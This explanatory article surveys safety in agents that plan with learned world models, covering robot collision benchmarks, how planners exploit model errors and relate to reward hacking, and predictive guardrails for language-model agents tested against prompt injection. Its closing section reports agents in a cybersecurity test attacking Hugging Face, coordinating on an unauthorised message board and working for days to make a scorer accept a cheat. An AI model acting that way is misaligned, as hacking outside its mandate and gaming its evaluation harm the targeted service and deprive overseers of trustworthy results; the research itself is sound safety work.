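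The main measure is safe success, completing the task without touching the obstacle. In simulated tasks with the obstacle near the object, SafeDojo's policies achieved this in 53.3% of attempts, compared with 45.0% for SafeVLA, the best model-free method. With the obstacle in positions that no policy had trained on, SafeDojo reached 49.6% and SafeVLA 49.5%.

Safe success combines skill and safety, so an agent can raise it without colliding less often. On average across the 16 tasks of the first test, SafeDojo collided in about 27% of episodes and SafeVLA in 29%, so most of SafeDojo's lead there came from completing more tasks. In the second test, SafeDojo collided in 26% of episodes and SafeVLA in 24%.

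The world model reduced the number of collisions needed for training. SafeDojo learned from 750 recorded simulated collisions for each group of four tasks, and practising in imagination added none. One of SafeVLA's training runs on such a group had 4,282 collisions.

In SafeDojo's ablations, which cover only one simulated task, looking ahead contributed little to the collision estimates. By default, SafeDojo estimates collisions from the current state and the next eight actions. Adding the states that the world model predicts for those actions raised safe success only from 48% to 50%, and the robot completed slightly fewer tasks overall. Removing the collision estimates lowered safe success to 38%. Changing the initial size of the collision penalty had a larger effect than either change, with safe success ranging from 26% to 58%.

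The researchers also tested the policies on real Franka robot arms. They used five tasks, each with a box in the robot's way, and ran ten trials per task. All the collision data still came from simulation, and the real-world training data was 50 collision-free demonstrations per task. The table gives successes out of 50 trials.

| Method | World model | Collision penalty or limit | Completed tasks | Completed without contact |
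|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDojo | Yes | Yes | 38 | 35 |
| WoVR | Yes | No | 33 | 11 |
| WMPO | Yes | No | 26 | 9 |
| SafeVLA | No | Yes | 20 | 18 |
| PPO | No | No | 18 | 7 |

The methods with a world model completed more tasks, but about two-thirds of WoVR's and WMPO's successes involved hitting the box. For SafeDojo and SafeVLA, which take collisions into account, the proportion was 10% or less. This suggests that the world model mainly helped the robots complete tasks, while the collision penalty reduced collisions. The table leaves out contact during failed attempts, so it doesn't give the total number of collisions.

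Physical tests of this kind are still small. The race car experiments by Wendl and colleagues and by Vignola and colleagues provide evidence of safe learning on real hardware, but from only a few runs. The Franka arms did not learn by trial and error in the real world, so their results show how well a finished policy transfers, not whether a robot can learn safely.

### How far the results reach

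None of the main comparisons changes only the world model. SPOWL and PPO-Lag, for example, also differ in how they learn their policies and use their data. Comparing ITES with Gorbov and colleagues' hierarchical agent without a world model comes closer to a controlled test, but those two also estimate safety differently. The reductions in cost therefore measure the effect of whole designs, not of the world model alone.

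There are also too few tests to establish that serious accidents are rare. In a driving simulator, SafeDreamer reached its destination in all ten test drives. An agent that fails on a quarter of its drives would still complete ten in a row about 6% of the time. The test drives also used the same road as the training, although the positions of the other vehicles varied.

Finally, all these agents learn from costs or collision labels that a simulator supplies. In a real office, someone would have to build a detector or label the data to provide that signal. SafeDojo's labels also record only whether the robot touched an obstacle, not how hard. The tests therefore don't measure side effects that the cost leaves out.

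## What happens when the imagined future is wrong?

In their survey, Wang and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show how a small error can lead to an unsafe act. A robot is approaching an obstacle that its camera can no longer see. Its internal state loses the obstacle's location, so its world model predicts a clear path and its planner chooses that path. Commands take a moment to reach the wheels, which leaves too little time to stop.

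The prediction and the plan were both reasonable for the state the robot had recorded. Wang and colleagues trace a failure to the earliest safety-relevant error, which here was in the robot's memory. If the model had predicted the collision and the planner had failed to account for it, the planner would have been at fault. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes which plan looks safest. A missing obstacle does this, but the wrong shade of sky in a predicted image does not.

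Few studies follow an error from a prediction to its consequences. Wang and colleagues grade evidence by whether an experiment tests the world model itself, a neighbouring component or only the whole system. They separately record whether it measures predictions, plans, behaviour or long-term operation. Many of the studies they review test world models directly, but they usually measure prediction error or performance in a set task. The studies of gaps in training data give no accident rates for deployed systems, and no study of memory follows an outdated belief through to real harm.

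### Why do small errors grow?

In a rollout, the model uses each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction. Suppose each step is right with a probability of 0.98, independently of the others. The chance that every step is right is then

$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

for ten and fifty steps. For the car that needs 25 steps to stop, it is about 0.60.

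In practice, a model's prediction errors are rarely independent. A wrong prediction can produce a state unlike any in the training data, which makes the next prediction worse. Errors can also shrink. If a model slightly misjudges a car's speed, that error disappears once the car brakes to a stop.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, work out how much damage such errors can do. They assume that no predicted state is off by more than $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ and no predicted reward by more than $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$. A constant $L_f$ limits how many times larger a small difference between two states can become in one step. $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ similarly limit how strongly the reward and the policy's action react to a small difference. In a deterministic world, the gap between a policy's imagined and real returns is then at most

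$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_{\text{rew}} + \frac{\gamma m L_r}{1-\gamma m L_f}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}\right), \qquad \text{where } m = 1+L_\pi$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, $L_r = 1$ and $L_\pi = 0.5$, the formula multiplies the reward error by 10. It multiplies the dynamics error by about 42 if $L_f$ is 0.5, and by about 245 if $L_f$ is 0.7. The dynamics error is multiplied by more because an error in a predicted state also shifts all the states after it, while an error in a predicted reward affects only one step.

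The bound applies only if $\gamma m L_f$ is below 1, which excludes systems where small differences grow quickly. It held in all 525 simulated cases that Timor and colleagues checked. But in the median case it was about 65 times larger than the real gap, so it works as a worst-case limit but doesn't predict the size of the gap well.

They also show that random errors in the reward do less harm than systematic ones. In REINFORCE, a basic policy-learning method, noise that averages to zero makes learning less steady, but more rollouts reduce the effect. More rollouts don't remove a systematic error. If a reward model always underestimates the harm of hitting glass doors, the agent will learn the same mistake even from a million imagined trips.

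The usual defence is to keep rollouts short and plan again at every step. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) plans only three steps ahead and uses a learned value estimate for everything later. In some of its tasks, planning further ahead made the agent perform worse. Spieler and Behnke suggest the model may be inaccurate over rollouts longer than those it trained on.

If a car needs 25 steps to stop, an agent that plans only three steps ahead can't foresee a crash in time, so it has to rely on its value estimate, which it learns from experience, to detect the danger. Replanning after each new observation also corrects only mistakes that the agent can still undo, so it doesn't help if the first action of a plan leads to an irrecoverable state.

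### Why do planners pick out the model's mistakes?

Suppose a planner compares 500 equally good plans, and the model's estimate of each plan contains a random error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The plan with the highest estimate will on average look about 30 points better than it is, because picking the highest estimate favors plans that the model overrates. This effect grows with the number of plans compared.

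Researchers call the resulting failure model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines it through the ranking of policies. Let $J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the real dynamics $\mathcal{T}$, and let $\mathcal{T}'$ be the world model. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi)$$

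In other words, the model ranks the two policies the wrong way round.

The following example adds numbers to a construction from one of the paper's proofs. A robot walks along a ledge and earns 1 per step until it falls, after which it earns nothing. It can keep to the left or to the right. In reality, the left side is safe and the right side has a 2% chance of a fall at each step, but the model has the two sides swapped. With a discount factor of 0.99, the risky side is worth $1/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.98) \approx 33.6$.

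| Policy | Real return | Return in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep left | 100 | 33.6 |
| Keep right | 33.6 | 100 |

The model's probabilities are never off by more than two percentage points, so it would probably score well on a test of prediction accuracy. But a planner that relies on it keeps right, and the robot has an 87% chance of falling within 100 steps.

According to the paper's main theorem, such reversals are almost unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large set of policies, meaning one that includes all small adjustments to at least one policy. Some pair of policies in the set is reversed unless the model and reality rank all the policies identically, or one of the two gives them all the same return. The proof strategy is to find a small adjustment to a policy that raises the return in the model and lowers it in reality. The result also holds if the agent chooses only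 among nearly optimal policies, or only among policies that leave little to chance.

The title slightly overstates the theorem, because an inaccurate model can still rank policies correctly. In one of the paper's examples, the model mixes the true dynamics with 30% pure randomness and still ranks a family of policies in the right order. The theorem guarantees only that a reversal exists. The reversal may be tiny, and the planner may never find it. The proof covers only environments with finitely many states and actions.

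### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

Since small reversals may not matter, the paper also asks when it is possible to rule out large ones. It calls a model and reality $\varepsilon$-exploitable if they prefer opposite policies and each does so by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $\delta$ be the largest error in the model's transition probabilities. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no such reversal can occur as long as the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most

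$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

| Largest model error $\delta$ | Tolerated reversal $\varepsilon$ | Safe horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 8 |
| 2% | 10 | 28 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 33 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 106 |

Making the model 20 times more accurate extends the safe horizon only about fourfold. A simpler but stricter rule is to keep the effective horizon below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, so planning twice as far ahead requires cutting the model's error to a quarter.

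The ledge is the worst case for a given error, and most models will do better than the formula suggests. For two very inaccurate models with a discount factor of 0.9, the formula's upper limits on the size of a reversal were about 8.5 and 8.8, but the largest reversals that occurred were 4.35 and 0.66.

A small reversal in return can still be a serious safety problem. If the designer of the ledge robot shortens the effective horizon to 8 steps, the two sides are worth 8 and about 7, so the reversal is within a tolerance of 1. But the planner still keeps right and the robot falls just as often, because the shorter horizon only reduces how much a fall lowers the return. To prevent this, the designer would need to penalise the fall heavily or set a separate limit on its probability.

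### How does this relate to reward hacking?

The definition of model exploitation is based on Skalse and colleagues' 2022 definition of reward hacking, in which two reward functions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders while the dynamics stay the same. One could be the reward that a designer wrote down and the other the reward that the designer wanted.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking. In the ledge example, this means finding a second reward function that makes keeping right the better policy in the real world. The proof constructs this function by rewarding whatever the wrongly preferred policy does more often than the other policy.

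Some reward hacking can't be treated as model exploitation. Suppose one reward function gives a reward of 1 for pressing a red button and another gives a reward of 1 for pressing a blue button. The two functions rank the buttons differently, and no error in the world model could change either ranking, because neither reward depends on what happens next. A perfect model would therefore prevent all model exploitation but still leave some reward hacking.

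Limiting the agent to a short list of policies also helps less with world models than with reward functions. Skalse and colleagues' work implies that, for almost any short list, a designer can find a different reward function that never reverses the original ranking of those policies. The 2026 paper found no equivalent guarantee for world models, and in the ledge example exploitation is possible with only two policies.

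### Does it help to penalise uncertainty?

A common defence relies on an ensemble of networks, whose predictions tend to agree where there is plenty of data and to differ where there is little. The planner can subtract a penalty for this disagreement from the predicted reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ measures the disagreement and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is. If the ledge robot has rarely walked on the right, its networks might estimate the chance of a fall there at 0%, 1% and 5%. A large enough penalty then keeps it on the side where it has walked more often.

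Spieler and Behnke's planner uses a penalty of this kind because an earlier study found that TD-MPC2, one of the agents they build on, overestimates values. They also tested their planner without the penalty, using trained models from another agent, BMPC.

| Task | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a two-link pendulum | 596 | 583 |
| Humanoid running | 531 | 524 |
| Humanoid reaching for a point | 4,348 | 4,239 |
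| Pressing a button (success rate) | 67% | 100% |

With three training runs per task, the spread within each task is larger than the difference in the first three rows. The penalised planner did worse at pressing the button. Spieler and Behnke attribute the small benefit to BMPC's more accurate value estimates. The penalty mattered more when their planner also chose the actions during training. But when they added the penalty to TD-MPC2's own planner, performance fell in all three groups of tasks, even though TD-MPC2 is the agent that overestimates values.

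Their penalty multiplies the disagreement between several value estimates by the average of those estimates, so it becomes a bonus for uncertainty when the average is negative. This is unlikely to matter in tasks with positive rewards, but it could affect safety in a task with large penalties for violations.

Some of TD-MPC2's results suggest that model exploitation is a smaller problem in practice than one might expect from the theory. Its planner evaluates 512 sequences of actions in each of at least six rounds, which gives it many chances to find the model's mistakes. Yet on eight simulated control tasks, the agent scored 657 on average with the planner and 367 when its policy acted alone. On eight tasks with a robot arm, its success rate was 67% with the planner and 38% without. If the planner had mainly been finding errors in the model, planning should have lowered these scores. The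 planner looked only three steps ahead and replanned at every step, and the results are consistent with these precautions working. However, the results measure return, and a rare accident may hardly change the average.

An uncertainty penalty also can't detect a mistake that all the networks share. Since they learn from the same data, they may all make the same wrong prediction with high confidence. Thomas and colleagues exclude this case from their guarantees by assuming that the model is calibrated. Wang and colleagues point out that uncertainty estimates can become less reliable when conditions change.

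### What if the model leaves out the danger?

A world model that learns mainly to predict reward may discard information about a vase that doesn't affect the reward. Several of the studies that Wang and colleagues review found that a model that learns to reproduce whole images can instead use up its capacity on a background that is easy to predict but irrelevant to the task.

Memory can fail in similar ways. The agent may forget an obstacle it saw earlier, or keep planning around one that has since moved. An ensemble offers little protection if all its networks start from the same internal state, because none of them can predict damage to a vase that the state leaves out.

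The position paper *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* examines this problem for symbolic planners, which describe the world as a list of facts, such as whether a door is open. In the past, people usually wrote the model and the goal together, so they had to think about which facts mattered. With a learned model, the person who sets the goal may not know which facts it contains, or may misunderstand them. For example, they may not know how small an object must be to count as "small". An untrained user may expect the planner to apply common sense.

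If the model can't represent a broken vase, the designer can't directly tell the planner to avoid breaking one. If it can represent a broken vase but wrongly predicts that the robot can't break the vase, a ban won't help either, because no plan will appear to violate it.

Learned models could also make side effects easier to avoid. A large, general-purpose model might include many facts the designer never thought to specify. The planner could then try to change as few of them as possible, or check whether its plan would stop others from reaching their goals. In one example, a robot truck's only goal is to reach a factory, but it leaks oil along the way, which blocks the path of a beaver and a raccoon. Because the model includes the oil, the planner can find a route on which the truck cleans up a few patches.

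Researchers wrote that model by hand and deliberately included the oil, so the example shows what a planner can do with the right facts, but not that a learned model would contain them. The paper recommends training models to predict more effects than the current goal requires and watching for side effects while the agent carries out its plan.

### How can a model predict a hazard it has never met?

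If a hazard appears in one in 1,000 steps, a recording of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of containing no examples. With 3,000 steps, the chance is still about 5%. More data don't always help, because the recordings also have to include the dangerous action. Thousands of hours of cars driving along a cliff road may not include a single car turning towards the edge. When a planner evaluates that turn, the model's prediction is then only a guess. Conditions can also change after the recordings end, for example when a road freezes for the first time.

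Planning with imagined futures may therefore require experience of the dangerous states it was meant to help the agent avoid. Recorded accidents, controlled failures and the designer's knowledge can supply some of it, but mostly for hazards someone has already thought of.

An agent that avoids everything its model is unsure about collects no data there, so the model stays unsure. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in agents that learn by imitating an expert. Its method, RECON, trains two policies that share a world model. The main policy avoids uncertain predictions, while the explorer looks for uncertain states from which the main policy should be able to get back to expert-like behaviour. RECON checks this by imagining what the main policy would do from those states. The explorer controls 150 of the 500 steps in a full training episode and is not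 used after training.

Chen and colleagues compared RECON with CMIL, which trains the same kind of cautious policy but has no explorer. Both had the same amount of real experience. The table shows success rates averaged over three runs.

| Task | Conditions | CMIL | RECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | Normal | 41% | 100% |
| Closing a tap | Normal | 30% | 70% |
| Closing a tap | Delayed | 5% | 85% |
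| Pressing a handle | Normal | 75% | 70% |
| Opening a drawer | Disturbed | 100% | 93% |

In the maze, the cautious agent had little experience of recovering near a bend, so its momentum could carry it into the wall. Its caution lowered its performance and left it less able to correct a mistake. Seeking out uncertain states was not enough by itself. When Chen and colleagues removed the requirement that the main policy be able to recover, performance fell later in training, most clearly in the maze and in a running task.

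These experiments don't test safety. "Recoverable" here means that the agent can return to expert-like behaviour, not that it will avoid violations on the way. RECON also estimates recoverability with the same world model whose predictions are uncertain, so a state next to an unknown cliff could look recoverable. Its predictions of recovery matched the outcomes well in real rollouts, but Chen and colleagues say the predictions still need to become more reliable further from the existing data, which is where an unseen hazard is most likely to be.

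## Does looking ahead make language-model agents safer?

A language model can often describe a hazard it has never caused. During pretraining, its first stage of training, it learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, including accident reports and safety instructions. Engineers can then turn it into an agent that carries out tasks on a computer or controls a robot by proposing one action at a time.

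They commonly tune such agents with policy-gradient methods, which use rewards to adjust how likely the model is to produce each output. A widely used example is GRPO, the method in *Train An Imaginative Agent*. The agent attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares the reward $r_i$ of each attempt with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

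If two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the successes have an $A_i$ of about 1.73 and the failures about −0.58. Training then makes the words of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failed ones less likely. The tuning is model-free because it doesn't involve predicting what the environment will do.

Language-model agents already know a lot before tuning begins. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) argues that pretraining teaches language models how websites and devices respond to actions. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of agents that anticipated risks without any added predictor. One agent had to clean an electric fan and switched it off first to avoid a shock. Another worked out that an "anonymous" signature on a petition could still reveal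 who had complained.

The strong claim that model-free learners cannot anticipate danger is therefore wrong for these agents. The weaker claim is still partly true, because somebody had to discover that wet electrical equipment is dangerous, but the agent could learn this from text instead of from its own accidents.

An agent that knows about a risk may still not act on it. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, an agent making a group reservation considered checking with the provider first and called this option safer, but then submitted the reservation without waiting for a reply. Developers have responded to such problems with predictive guardrails, which forecast the consequences of a proposed action and can block the action or warn the agent.

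### Checking an action before it runs

Most guardrails for agents are reactive, meaning they check whether an action looks safe in the present situation. Chen and colleagues observed a case where this isn't enough. An agent setting up a programming project may change the computer's main version of Python to get the code running. The change looks like a harmless upgrade, but it breaks other software that depends on the old version, and repairing the damage may require reinstalling the whole system.

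SafePred, their predictive guardrail, uses a language model as its world model. It works as follows:

1. Before the task, a language model turns written safety guidelines into a list of rules. SafePred adds a general rule that actions must serve the user's task.
2. The agent proposes an action.
3. The world model receives a text description of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the rules, the agent's plan and its most recent steps.
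4. It describes the short-term consequences, such as a window opening or a file changing. It also describes the longer-term ones, such as whether the action would block later steps or do something irreversible.
5. It lists the rules that the action would break and explains why. SafePred converts this list into a risk score.
6. If the score is at or below a threshold, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, it receives an explanation and a suggested alternative, revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a maximum number of attempts.

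In one test, the agent was about to type a made-up administrator password into a command. The world model predicted that the password could end up in logs or scripts. After this feedback, the agent stopped at the password prompt and waited for a person.

The longer-term prediction in step 4 is a verbal judgement about the rest of the task. Unlike the planners that simulate a car's next 15 steps, SafePred doesn't simulate the later screens one by one, because Chen and colleagues consider such step-by-step simulations unreliable when websites change or attackers interfere.

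Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with an agent based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. OS-Harm contains tasks in office programs, email and other software. WASP tests prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text on a page, hoping the agent will obey it. HarmonyGuard is a reactive guardrail that also gives the agent feedback.

| Test | Guardrail | Followed the rules | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
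| OS-Harm | None | 87.0% | 22.0% |
| OS-Harm | HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% |
| OS-Harm | SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% |
| WASP | None | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| WASP | HarmonyGuard | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| WASP | SafePred | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred improved both safety and task completion, so the agent didn't become safer simply by doing less. However, most of the safety improvement was in handling immediate risks. Chen and colleagues class all the WASP attacks as short-term, and only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as long-term. The agent followed the rules in 41 of those 44 tasks without a guardrail, and in all 44 with SafePred. It also followed them in all 44 when its prompt included a general safety instruction, but it then completed only one of the tasks.

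SafePred's published completion rate on the long-term tasks is 35%, but this seems to be the rate for all of OS-Harm. The other totals imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 long-term tasks (25%) with SafePred and 10 without a guardrail. The evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harm therefore comes from three tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests contain few delayed or cumulative harms.

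Several guardrails also labelled individual steps of recorded WASP attempts as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. If SafePred is only slightly better at recognising unsafe actions, its advantage in completing tasks probably comes more from its feedback and replanning.

On OS-Harm, SafePred nearly doubled the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes) and roughly tripled the running time. A version that needs less computation uses a world model with 8 billion parameters, trained to imitate larger models' predictions. With it, the agent followed the rules in 94% of the OS-Harm tasks but completed only 23%, about as many as with no guardrail. This world model's training examples came from OS-Harm, so it may do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

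### Predicting risk without generating text

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) predicts the result of each action without writing the prediction out. A language model converts the task, the current observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A much smaller recurrent network, which carries a fixed-size summary of the history from step to step, then predicts the state that would follow the action. From this predicted state, DreamGuard estimates the risk that the action is itself hazardous and the risk that the agent is heading towards a hazard.

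For the second estimate, the training labels rise as the hazard approaches. If the first hazardous action comes at step $t_{\text{haz}}$, the label for each of the three steps before it is

$$y_t = e^{-(t_{\text{haz}}-t-1)/1.5}$$

The label is 0.26 three steps before the hazard, 0.51 two steps before, 1 immediately before, and 0 at all earlier steps. The method resembles Lipton and colleagues' fear model. DreamGuard combines the two estimates with its recent warnings, then allows, holds or blocks the action. To limit false alarms, Lin and colleagues set the thresholds using recorded sequences without hazards.

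DreamGuard took about 25 milliseconds per check on average, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred. The table shows how many dangerous sequences of actions each guardrail flagged, followed by how many safe ones it flagged by mistake.

| Test | DreamGuard | SafePred |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% / 3.7% | 37.0% / 44.4% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% / 29.4% | 33.5% / 5.1% |
| ASB | 74.2% / 13.6% | 37.5% / 1.2% |
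| ASSE-Security | 77.2% / 9.8% | 14.7% / 30.8% |

DreamGuard did best on SafetyDrift, the only one of the four tests designed for risks that build up over many steps. Its training data also came from SafetyDrift, though Lin and colleagues tested it on separate sequences. On AgentDojo, DreamGuard flagged nearly 30% of the safe sequences, far more than SafePred did. These tests also don't measure any benefit from SafePred's feedback, because the sequences had already been recorded.

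A live test with a GPT-5.1 agent and simulated tools gave a fairer comparison. It had 48 unsafe cases and 52 harmless ones. Without a guardrail, the agent stayed safe in 19% of the unsafe cases and completed 94% of the harmless ones. SafePred raised the safety rate to 42% but lowered completion to 67%. DreamGuard raised the safety rate to 73%, with 90% completion. TS-Guard, a reactive guardrail, had the same completion rate and a safety rate of 67%, so DreamGuard kept the agent safe in three more cases. The agent still acted unsafely in 13 of the 48 unsafe cases with DreamGuard.

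DreamGuard can stop an action but can't suggest a safer one. It also gives no written explanation for its risk estimates, so its reasoning is harder for a person to check than SafePred's.

### Does more prediction bring more safety?

Zhao and colleagues examined how an agent's predictions affect its next action. They asked whether giving predictions more control over that action makes agents safer, whether the predictions are reliable, and whether agents use them.

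To answer the first question, they compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent had no external predictor. In the second, it could consult one but could ignore the answer. In the third, a guardrail checked every eligible action and blocked those it judged too risky, as SafePred does. The same language model normally served as both agent and predictor.

The experiments used office-style digital tasks and simulated household tasks. The safety score for the digital tasks runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the agent breaks rules about tools, files or information. For the household tasks, the table shows the percentage that the agent completed with confirmed safety. Each cell gives the results for no predictor, optional use of one, and mandatory checks, in that order.

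| Model | Digital: safety score | Digital: completion score | Household: safe successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

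On the digital tasks, mandatory checks raised all four models' safety scores by 2.7 to 10.1 points, though GLM and GPT also completed noticeably less. On the household tasks, only Gemini succeeded safely more often. Agents with mandatory checks used about six times as many tokens as agents without a predictor on the digital tasks and three times as many on the household ones.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. GPT-5.6-Terra never used the optional predictor in the household tasks, yet its rate of safe success fell from 27.5% to 22.0%. It received no predictions, so their content can't have caused the fall. Zhao and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so other differences of this size are hard to interpret, though Gemini's larger gain of 12.6 points is more convincing.

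Optional predictions made Qwen less safe on the digital tasks, and did so again when Zhao and colleagues replaced its predictor with Gemini or DeepSeek. One possible reason is that the agent treats a low risk estimate as permission to proceed. In one digital task, an agent prepared a compliance report and then consulted the predictor, which found no risk. The agent submitted the report unchanged, and the evaluator recorded a violation of an access rule.

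On the digital tasks, agents changed their next action after a consultation in 88% to 95% of recorded cases, but only 0% to 20% of the recorded outcomes were corrections from unsafe to safe. The two ranges have different denominators, so they aren't directly comparable, but agents often seem to react to a prediction without becoming safer.

### How far ahead can language models predict risk?

For the second question, Zhao and colleagues gave seven models the beginning of a recorded task and a proposed action. The models had to predict whether that action, or a particular later one, would break a safety rule. Their predictions extended up to six actions ahead in the digital tasks and three in the household tasks.

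Overall accuracy was misleading because most actions were safe. Suppose 10 actions out of 100 are risky, and a model recognises three of them and raises no false alarms. It is right 93% of the time, but its recall, the share of risks it detects, is only 30%. For several models, recall fell sharply after the first action even though accuracy hardly changed. These models also became worse at identifying which rule the agent would break.

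The decline wasn't uniform. Some models recovered at later steps, and Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, kept fairly stable recall when it judged the later action directly. Predicting the intervening steps one at a time didn't reliably help. With the full safety rules and a horizon of six actions, Qwen3.5-27B was more accurate overall when it predicted these steps, but detected fewer risks.

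This test is stricter in one respect than a guardrail needs, because the models had to predict the risk of one particular later action, which depends on both what the agent chooses to do and how the environment responds. A model that correctly predicted a privacy breach but placed it one step too early would get both steps wrong. The results show that these models can't reliably forecast the course of a task, but the models may be better at predicting that a plan will end badly than their scores suggest.

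### Why can a guardrail work with a damaged prediction?

For the third question, Zhao and colleagues kept the mandatory checks but changed the feedback. In one version, they replaced the explanation with irrelevant text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 with normal feedback to 88.6 with the irrelevant text, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9.

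The prediction may still have affected safety, because the irrelevant version kept the predictor's original judgement of whether the action was risky. So did three other versions, which removed the explanation, garbled it or replaced it with filler. The guardrail could therefore still block actions on the basis of a real prediction. The result shows that Qwen didn't need a meaningful explanation to get the safety benefit, although it completed less without one. GLM's safety score also rose with three of these versions, while Gemini's fell.

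Only one version reversed the guardrail's judgement itself, so it tended to block safe actions and allow risky ones. The table compares that version with normal feedback and with a sandbox, which ran the proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and reported what happened. Each cell gives the safety score followed by the completion score on the digital tasks.

| Feedback | Qwen | GLM | Gemini |
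|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed prediction | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Sandbox | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

Reversing the prediction gave the highest safety scores, probably because the agents got so little done. A robot can likewise avoid obstacles by standing still, so a high safety score alone is poor evidence that the predictions are good.

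The sandbox gave the agent the actual result of the action instead of a prediction. This raised Gemini's safety score by ten points over normal feedback but made almost no difference for Qwen and GLM. Agents still committed some violations even with correct information about the next step, because testing one action in a sandbox doesn't show what the agent will do afterwards.

A guardrail can detect a hazard and still allow the dangerous action. In one household task, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and recommended switching the strip off, but the simulator didn't allow this. When the agent proposed pouring a second time, the predictor again detected that the strip was live but scored the risk at only 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

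These experiments suggest that a guardrail can help partly by interrupting the agent. A blocked action can't do harm, and the agent has to choose another. Researchers could measure this effect with a guardrail that blocks the same share of actions at random. Zhao and colleagues didn't run this test, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from predicting danger correctly.

Interruption is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Predicting the next state helped DreamGuard avoid false alarms. When Lin and colleagues removed this prediction, DreamGuard flagged about as many dangerous sequences on ASSE-Security, but its false alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 25.4%. SafePred's agent also completed more tasks than it did without a guardrail, which is hard to explain by interruption alone. That agent used an older model and faced many prompt injections, so it may have made more mistakes that feedback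 could correct than the newer agents in Zhao and colleagues' study did.

### Can training improve an agent's foresight?

Agima, the agent in *Train An Imaginative Agent*, learns to make its own predictions, rather than having a guardrail add them after training. Unlike Qwen with its irrelevant explanations, Agima clearly depends on what its predictions contain. It was tested on Sokoban levels with four boxes, where it saw the real board only after every five moves, and it solved 40% of them. It solved 1% when the researchers replaced its imagined images with blank ones, and 43% when it had perfectly accurate images. In a version of Pac-Man, the corresponding figures were 37%, 0% and 81%, so better predictions would help much more there.

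In one test, Agima had to solve two-box levels that were prone to deadlock, without seeing the real board along the way. Learning from examples that compared two complete plans raised its success rate from 22% to 60%.

Agima was then trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO, receiving a reward of 1 for solving a level and 0 otherwise. Before this stage, only 32% of the second plans it imagined followed a first plan that had failed in imagination. After 100 training steps, it imagined a second plan only when the first had failed. It also examined more alternatives at points where a wrong move would make the level unsolvable.

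The main experiments measure task success, not safety. In Sokoban, the two overlap because an agent that gets a box stuck also fails the level. But in an office, an agent can complete its task and still leak a file, and a reward for completion alone would count that as a success. No one has yet shown whether Agima's skill transfers to the safety tests for computer agents.

### Foresight in the Hugging Face attack

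In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), the agents had found a way to cheat on the test and then worked for days to make its automatic scorer accept the cheat.

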